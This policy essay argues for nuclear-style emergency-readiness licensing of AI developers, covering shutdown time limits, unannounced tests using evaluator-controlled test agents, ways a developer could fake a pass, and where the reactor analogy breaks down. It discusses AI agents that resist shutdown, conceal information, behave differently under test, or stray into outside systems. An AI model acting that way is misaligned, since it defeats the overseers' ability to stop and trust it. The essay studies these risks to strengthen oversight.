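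The scope includes internal models because OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. A condition covering only released products would have missed it, and the emergency provisions of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act have much the same gap. The allowance of 20 agents works like the 5 percent power limit for reactors, letting the developer keep testing while it prepares. At six actions a minute, 20 agents could take 1,800 actions in 15 minutes, which is still a problem but a much smaller one.

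The time limit for misuse needs a different starting point, because a log entry may look harmless until someone understands what the user was trying to do. The developer could have an hour from receiving a credible report to check it and restrict the model. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, evidence that someone is designing a dangerous pathogen leads to an emergency meeting. Safety-critical customers then keep the model, and everyone else gets the previous version. For theft, the developer could have five minutes from the start of an unusual transfer to cut it off.

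A victim may never answer the phone, so the developer should be able to meet the notification limit by trying every agreed contact and reaching the national cyber agency. The first call needs only to identify the affected system, describe what the agent did there and suggest an immediate step. A full written account could follow within three days.

Short time limits will cause false alarms. If a false alarm stops a company's agents for half an hour every week, the agents lose 26 hours of work a year, and staff may begin to ignore the alerts. The developer can reduce the disruption by first cutting off only the suspect agents' access to tools, and restoring it once someone has checked them. If a regulator punished every unnecessary stop, staff would learn to hesitate before stopping agents.

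### The test

The regulator appoints an outside evaluator, who picks a time within a six-month window. Two people at the company know the time, so they can call off the test if a real emergency begins. The duty team knows only that a test could come on any shift.

The evaluator sets up its own server and starts a group of test agents inside the developer's live systems. The agents only send harmless messages to that server, which their stated permissions forbid. The developer's monitoring should raise an alert, and the duty team should respond as it would to a real incident. The server records when the first and last messages arrive, so the evaluator doesn't need the developer's records to work out how long it took to stop the agents.

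Some of the test agents should ignore an instruction to stop, so that the team has to cut off their access or their computing power. If a developer's method is to ask the model to stop, the test will show that it works only on agents that comply.

To measure completeness, the evaluator also places test agents at random wherever the developer runs models, including research systems, older versions and rented computers. By the same arithmetic as for repeated exercises, if 59 agents are tested and all stop, the result would support a claim that the stop reaches at least 95 percent of agents. Supporting a claim of 999 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 agents, which is practical because software agents cost little to start. The sample must be random because 3,000 agents in one data centre give no information about the others.

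Meanwhile, a member of the evaluator's team plays the server's owner and waits for the developer's call. The national cyber agency can take part by letting the developer call its real duty line.

The regulator has to make several choices about the test. The easier option is sometimes good enough.

| Question | Easier option | Stricter option | When the easier one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do staff know the date? | Yes | No, and some tests are at night or on holidays | A full shutdown that could disrupt customers |
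| Where does the test run? | On a copy of the system | On the live system, including internal research | Rehearsing a step that could destroy data |
| What does the team stop? | Test agents only | Test agents and a small share of real traffic | The first trial of a new control |
| Who keeps the time? | The developer | The evaluator, on its own server | Routine drills between formal tests |
| When does the developer repeat it? | Every year | Also after each major change | Minor updates that leave the controls alone |

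The hardest choice is how much real service to interrupt. A test that stops only test agents gives weak evidence that the developer could stop a model with millions of users, but shutting down that model without warning could hurt people who rely on it. A reasonable compromise is to interrupt a small share of ordinary traffic without notice, excluding hospitals and emergency services, and to run one announced full shutdown at a quiet hour. The full shutdown also lets critical customers test their fallbacks.

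A major change could be a new family of models, a new computing provider, wider permissions for agents or a reorganised duty team. The developer will want a narrow definition, so it should not decide which changes count as major. It could report all changes to the evaluator every month and let the evaluator decide which ones require a new test.

### Signs of a hollow pass

The easiest way for a developer to pass the test without being ready is to make the test agents easy to find. If they all run under one account labelled as a test, the team can stop them with a command that would not work on other agents. The evaluator should check that the same command stops ordinary agents, and that nobody wrote it just for the test.

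A report can also leave out the slowest part of the response. A developer that starts the clock at the alert will report a fast response even if the alert came three days late. The evaluator should compare the time of the alert with the time of the first message on its own server. It should also check the staff roster, because a five-minute decision is weak evidence of readiness if the head of security happened to be in the room.

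Whether a shutdown is complete depends on what the developer counts. "We stopped every agent" may mean every agent on a list produced by the monitoring system, which would omit any agent the system failed to detect. Billing records and the activity of the computers themselves provide an independent count. If messages still reach the evaluator's server, the shutdown has failed, even if the control panel shows zero active agents.

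The report should name the person who confirmed receipt of the notification and state what that person did, because a timestamp on an outgoing email doesn't show that anyone read it.

Finally, the regulator should check who edited the report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received the full 61 pages from the monitoring pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They also had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the faults. Those terms may be acceptable for a voluntary trial, but for a licence, the evaluator should send the full report directly to the regulator and retest each repair before the developer passes the hold point.

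## Where the comparison with AI fails

A regulator that adapts a reactor rule for an AI developer assumes that reactors and AI are hazardous in similar enough ways for the rule to work. Researchers have long disagreed about this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and domestic safety regulation.

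Only the work on domestic regulation deals with rules like those for power plants. It is fairly new, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. This work proposes that developers prove that risks stay below preset thresholds, and that an outside body with technical expertise oversee them. Some of it also draws on nuclear liability law, which makes the operator pay for an accident up to a limit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the especially confident claim that the requirement for reactors to include accident-prevention features is "directly applicable to AI".

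Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, consists mostly of software and changes quickly. They add that private companies build it, and that countries agree less about its dangers than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Many of these criticisms target comparisons with nuclear weapons or proposals for an "IAEA for AI". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares AI with civilian nuclear power stations. This answers the objection that private companies build AI, but not the objection that AI is mostly software, because a reactor is a physical object in a known place and its accidents have a recognisable beginning.

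Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the comparison fails, because drafters learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. To use that lesson, they need to identify which feature the policy relies on that AI lacks, and how much of the policy would work without it.

### No site and no planning zone

Nuclear planners know where a release would start and that the dose generally falls with distance, so they can draw a circle around the plant, list the schools inside it and meet county officials years in advance. Planners could not have used distance from OpenAI to identify Services Australia as an organization that might be affected, but one of the company's agents entered the agency's Medicare portal in June 2026.

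Some AI harms also lack a clear beginning, so a crew required to declare an emergency within 15 minutes wouldn't know when to start counting. Mengesha's examples are a cyberattack that leads to a biosafety failure in a laboratory, and psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users.

However, a planning zone also identifies who needs a warning and who has to act, and an AI developer can list them without a map. It knows which cloud companies supply its computers and which customers run services that protect lives. It should be able to tell from its logs which outside systems a stray agent contacted. Developers can therefore be required to notify those affected and to rehearse with the cloud companies and the national cyber agency. They cannot prepare the victims in the same way, because a hacking agent could reach almost any organisation with an internet connection.

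### No agreed worst case

An offshore operator calculates how much oil could escape in a day, and a reactor's designers work through sequences of equipment failures. Regulators use the results to decide how much response capacity is enough. No comparable analysis exists for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for federal agencies and national laboratories to publish a hazard scale within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

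A scale would let regulators match safeguards to what a model can do, but they still would not know how often accidents happen. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee a near-term disaster that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The law firm notes that the leading laboratories have disclosed no incident that caused losses on that scale. Officials would have to forecast an accident without a record of similar ones, so the exact thresholds would make their judgement look more precise than it was.

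Mengesha suggests testing a plan against many possible futures instead of the most likely one. People who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still agree on what each of them would do if it began. A regulator can also work backwards from the cost of a test. Suppose a readiness test delays a release by a few days at a cost of $100 million, and a prepared response would avert 30 percent of a $100 billion loss. The test is worthwhile if the chance of that accident, over the time the developer would otherwise be unready, is above

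$100 million ÷ (0.30 × $100 billion) = 1 in 300

If the test costs $10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 3,000. Nobody knows the true probability, so this calculation can't settle the matter, but it shows why a cheap test is easier to defend than a long delay.

Time limits on stopping a model do not depend on a worst-case estimate, so the lack of one for AI affects them less than it affects rules about capacity. A regulator can measure how long a developer takes to cut off 1,000 agents, but has no way to calculate how many investigators or fallback services would be enough. Emergency planning for reactors involves some of this uncertainty too, since the evacuation at Fukushima extended about twice as far as the authorities had planned.

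### Harm before release

A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so a regulator can wait until construction is nearly finished before it demands proof of readiness. An AI model, however, may become dangerous during training, so a licence that governs only its release could come after an accident. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with broad permissions and out of regulators' sight. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that thieves can also steal a model before its release.

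Several recent proposals would start checking models before they are ready for release. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asks for more examination of models before companies use them internally as well as before they release them. California's November recommendations would require outside verification during training and development and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

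The hold point can move earlier, but an AI developer is less able than a reactor operator to predict what will happen after it. Engineers can predict how a reactor will behave when they raise it from 5 to 10 percent power. Anderljung and colleagues describe models whose overall performance improved smoothly while particular skills appeared quite suddenly, though other researchers dispute that pattern. If a hold point depends on a dangerous skill, the developer may pass it before noticing. It is safer to tie the hold point to something the developer sets directly, such as the number of agents or their access to outside systems.

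Such a limit is also harder to police than a limit on a reactor's power. A plant at full power sends electricity to the grid, whereas nobody outside a company can see it increase its internal agents from 20 to 2,000. The regulator would need continuous access to records of computer use.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The aviation regulator can ground an aircraft and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but nobody can do the same to a model once its developer has published the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a published model than could have built it.

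A developer could still face a hold point just before publishing a model, but it could not pass by demonstrating a shutdown. It would have to show that the rest of society could cope, for example because software companies had already fixed the flaws the model can find. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the affected company has a patch. Organisations outside the developer's control would have to do most of the work. Websites could remove copies and cloud companies could suspend known abusers, which might slow the damage but would not recall the model.

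A rule requiring shutdown capability for every model would ban the publication of weights, perhaps unintentionally, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people hold. Published weights also make access cheaper and allow independent research that helps the public hold developers to account. For a weak model, those benefits could easily outweigh the danger. If a government wants to forbid publication of the most dangerous models, it should argue for that openly and set a capability threshold, because an emergency exercise cannot show whether the benefits of publication outweigh the danger.

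### A product that keeps changing

The NRC licenses a particular reactor, and a customer cannot give that reactor a new function without its owner's knowledge. AI models often change in this way. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways to improve a model after release, such as further training on specialised data, better prompts, and connections to tools like search engines. Some of these do not change the model's weights. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found a string of characters that made it malfunction.

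An exhaustive test of one model version would soon be out of date, but a readiness condition mainly covers the people and controls around the model, which change more slowly. For example, the latest version's chemistry capabilities have little effect on whether the duty officer answers the phone at night. A regulator can therefore approve the response organisation once, then retest it regularly and after important changes.

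New users can make an old test misleading even if the model and the staff stay the same. Suppose a full shutdown in January causes only inconvenience, and a hospital begins to rely on the model in March. Another shutdown in June could hurt patients. The developer needs to keep its list of critical customers current and check that their fallbacks work.

### Speed and resistance

Many reactor accidents give people hours to act, and a reactor does not resist being shut down. AI agents can do harm in the time an official takes to join a call, and some may also resist shutdown. Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors that its models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information", according to a Reuters report cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence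 about what present models would do, but it is a good reason to test for resistance.

Exercises provide weaker evidence when an AI system might resist being stopped, a problem that nuclear plants do not have. A pump cannot detect a drill and work better during it, but some machine-learning models behave differently in tests than in use. A model that stops when an evaluator tells it to might not stop in an emergency. Evaluators can use test agents that ignore instructions, but these agents will resist only in ways their designers thought of.

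The developer therefore needs a way to stop the model that does not rely on its cooperation, such as using equipment the model cannot reach to cut its network connection. An exercise can show that this equipment works, but not that a much more capable system would never find a way round it. For such a system, the developer has to rely on prevention.

Speed also affects who should order a halt. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek one, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, whereas California's proposed order would take effect at once. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues for objective triggers and for limits on how far such powers go and how long they last. It notes that Pennsylvania voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days only after the state had used its powers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

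Both sides have a point, and a tested shutdown makes it easier to satisfy both. If the developer's controls stop the model within minutes, a judge can take a day to decide whether it should stay off. Without that initial shutdown, officials have to choose between a quick order with little review and a careful one that may come too late.

### Knowledge that stays with the developers

NRC engineers can check a reactor design against decades of research and operating records. AI regulators know much less than the companies they would oversee, and the gap may widen. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

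Martin and Kelly (2026) contend in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible for emergency readiness than for a model's safety. An evaluator who owns the server that test agents contact can see when their messages stop, without understanding why the model sent them. Outsiders have more trouble judging whether a test scenario covers the right danger, because the people most likely to know about a new danger work for the developer.

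*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes stationing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to their facilities and models. According to UA.News, California's advisers propose that licensed verification organisations give state regulators their unredacted findings. Either arrangement would help regulators choose better scenarios, if they could hire enough people who understood what they saw.

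Rival AI developers already have the knowledge to test one another's readiness. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* urges them to police one another, as nuclear operators have done since Three Mile Island, because an accident at one company would damage them all. It concedes that model weights are easier to hide than nuclear plants. AI companies also compete more directly than most nuclear operators did, so they should not grade one another's exercises, though they could help write the scenarios.

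### Rivals without the same condition

A strict licensing condition in one country could send AI business to companies that have made no emergency preparations, because customers may be able to switch to a developer in another country in an afternoon. Electricity customers on Long Island cannot switch to a less carefully regulated reactor abroad if the NRC delays a local one.

Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they do not know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position, since none knows which level of capability would be disastrous or whether the others would stop there.

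*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes international institutions to accompany domestic rules. The NPT is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz's review shows that such agreements can take a long time. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one work in the review, the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in restraint.

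A readiness condition depends less on foreign cooperation than a pause in development does, because a company that can quickly stop its own agents reduces the harm from its accidents whatever other companies do. A government can also apply the condition to every company that serves customers in its territory, including foreign ones. The government would have little power over a developer that stays out of that market, or over model weights published abroad.

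AI companies will still resist the condition because of cost. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to fight any delay, as Shoreham's owners did, so it needs to know the condition long before its model is ready.

### False comfort or a reason to prepare

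People have drawn opposite conclusions from these differences. Some conclude that readiness conditions for AI would do harm by making an uncontrolled technology look controlled. Lee Clarke's study of plans that reassure supports this worry, as does Japan's experience before Fukushima. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. Hatz also describes Stafford and colleagues' theoretical model of technology races, in which investment in safety can raise overall risk because it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner.

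Mengesha argues instead that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and that a society that cannot respond has to depend on prevention alone. If safeguards stop 99 percent of serious failures and 100 independent ones occur, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves most of the effort against existential risks, but doubts that the next dollar spent on it always does the most good.

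How much false comfort matters depends on how much the response can achieve. Let r be the share of the loss that a prepared response would avert, and m the factor by which overconfidence raises the chance of an accident. Preparation still reduces the expected loss if

m < 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If the response averts 90 percent of the loss, the accident would have to become ten times as likely to cancel the benefit. If it averts 30 percent, a rise of about 43 percent in the accident's likelihood would cancel it. If it averts only 2 percent, as it might after a theft of model weights, a rise of about 2 percent is enough. Nobody has measured m for AI developers, but the formula suggests that a regulator should worry most about false comfort where the response averts the least loss.

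Emergency preparation is therefore well justified for accidents that a developer can stop, but it risks creating false comfort about those it can't. A regulator can account for both points by stating on the certificate which accidents the test covered. It should also not treat a pass as a reason to relax any preventive safeguard.

### Which AI cases the condition fits

The table sorts the main cases by how much of the condition a regulator could use.

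| AI case | Fit | What a test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misuse of a model that the developer hosts | Good | How fast staff confirm a report and cut off the users or the function | Copies of harmful output that users have already saved |
| A stray agent on the developer's own computers, with controls beyond its reach | Good | How fast and completely the developer stops it | Repairs to the outside systems it entered |
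| A model in training or internal use | Partial | Whether monitoring and shutdown cover internal systems | Dangerous skills that nobody has noticed |
| A model that a customer or partner runs on its own computers | Partial | Whether the partner acts on the developer's warning | Partners that refuse or are slow to act |
| Harm that builds up slowly among users | Partial | Whether staff can restrict the model once they recognise the harm | When they should have recognised it |
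| Theft of weights | Poor | How fast the developer cuts off an unusual transfer | Everything after the thief has a complete copy |
| Published weights | None after publication | Nothing about shutdown | All later use |
| A system able to defeat the developer's controls | None | At most, that weaker systems stop | Whether this one would |

A developer can shut down a model that it alone hosts, but it can't stop every copy once the weights are published or stolen, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Passing a test of the ability to shut down a hosted model should therefore not count towards permission to publish its weights. After a theft, the developer may still need to shut down its own service, but the regulator should not treat that as containing the stolen copy.
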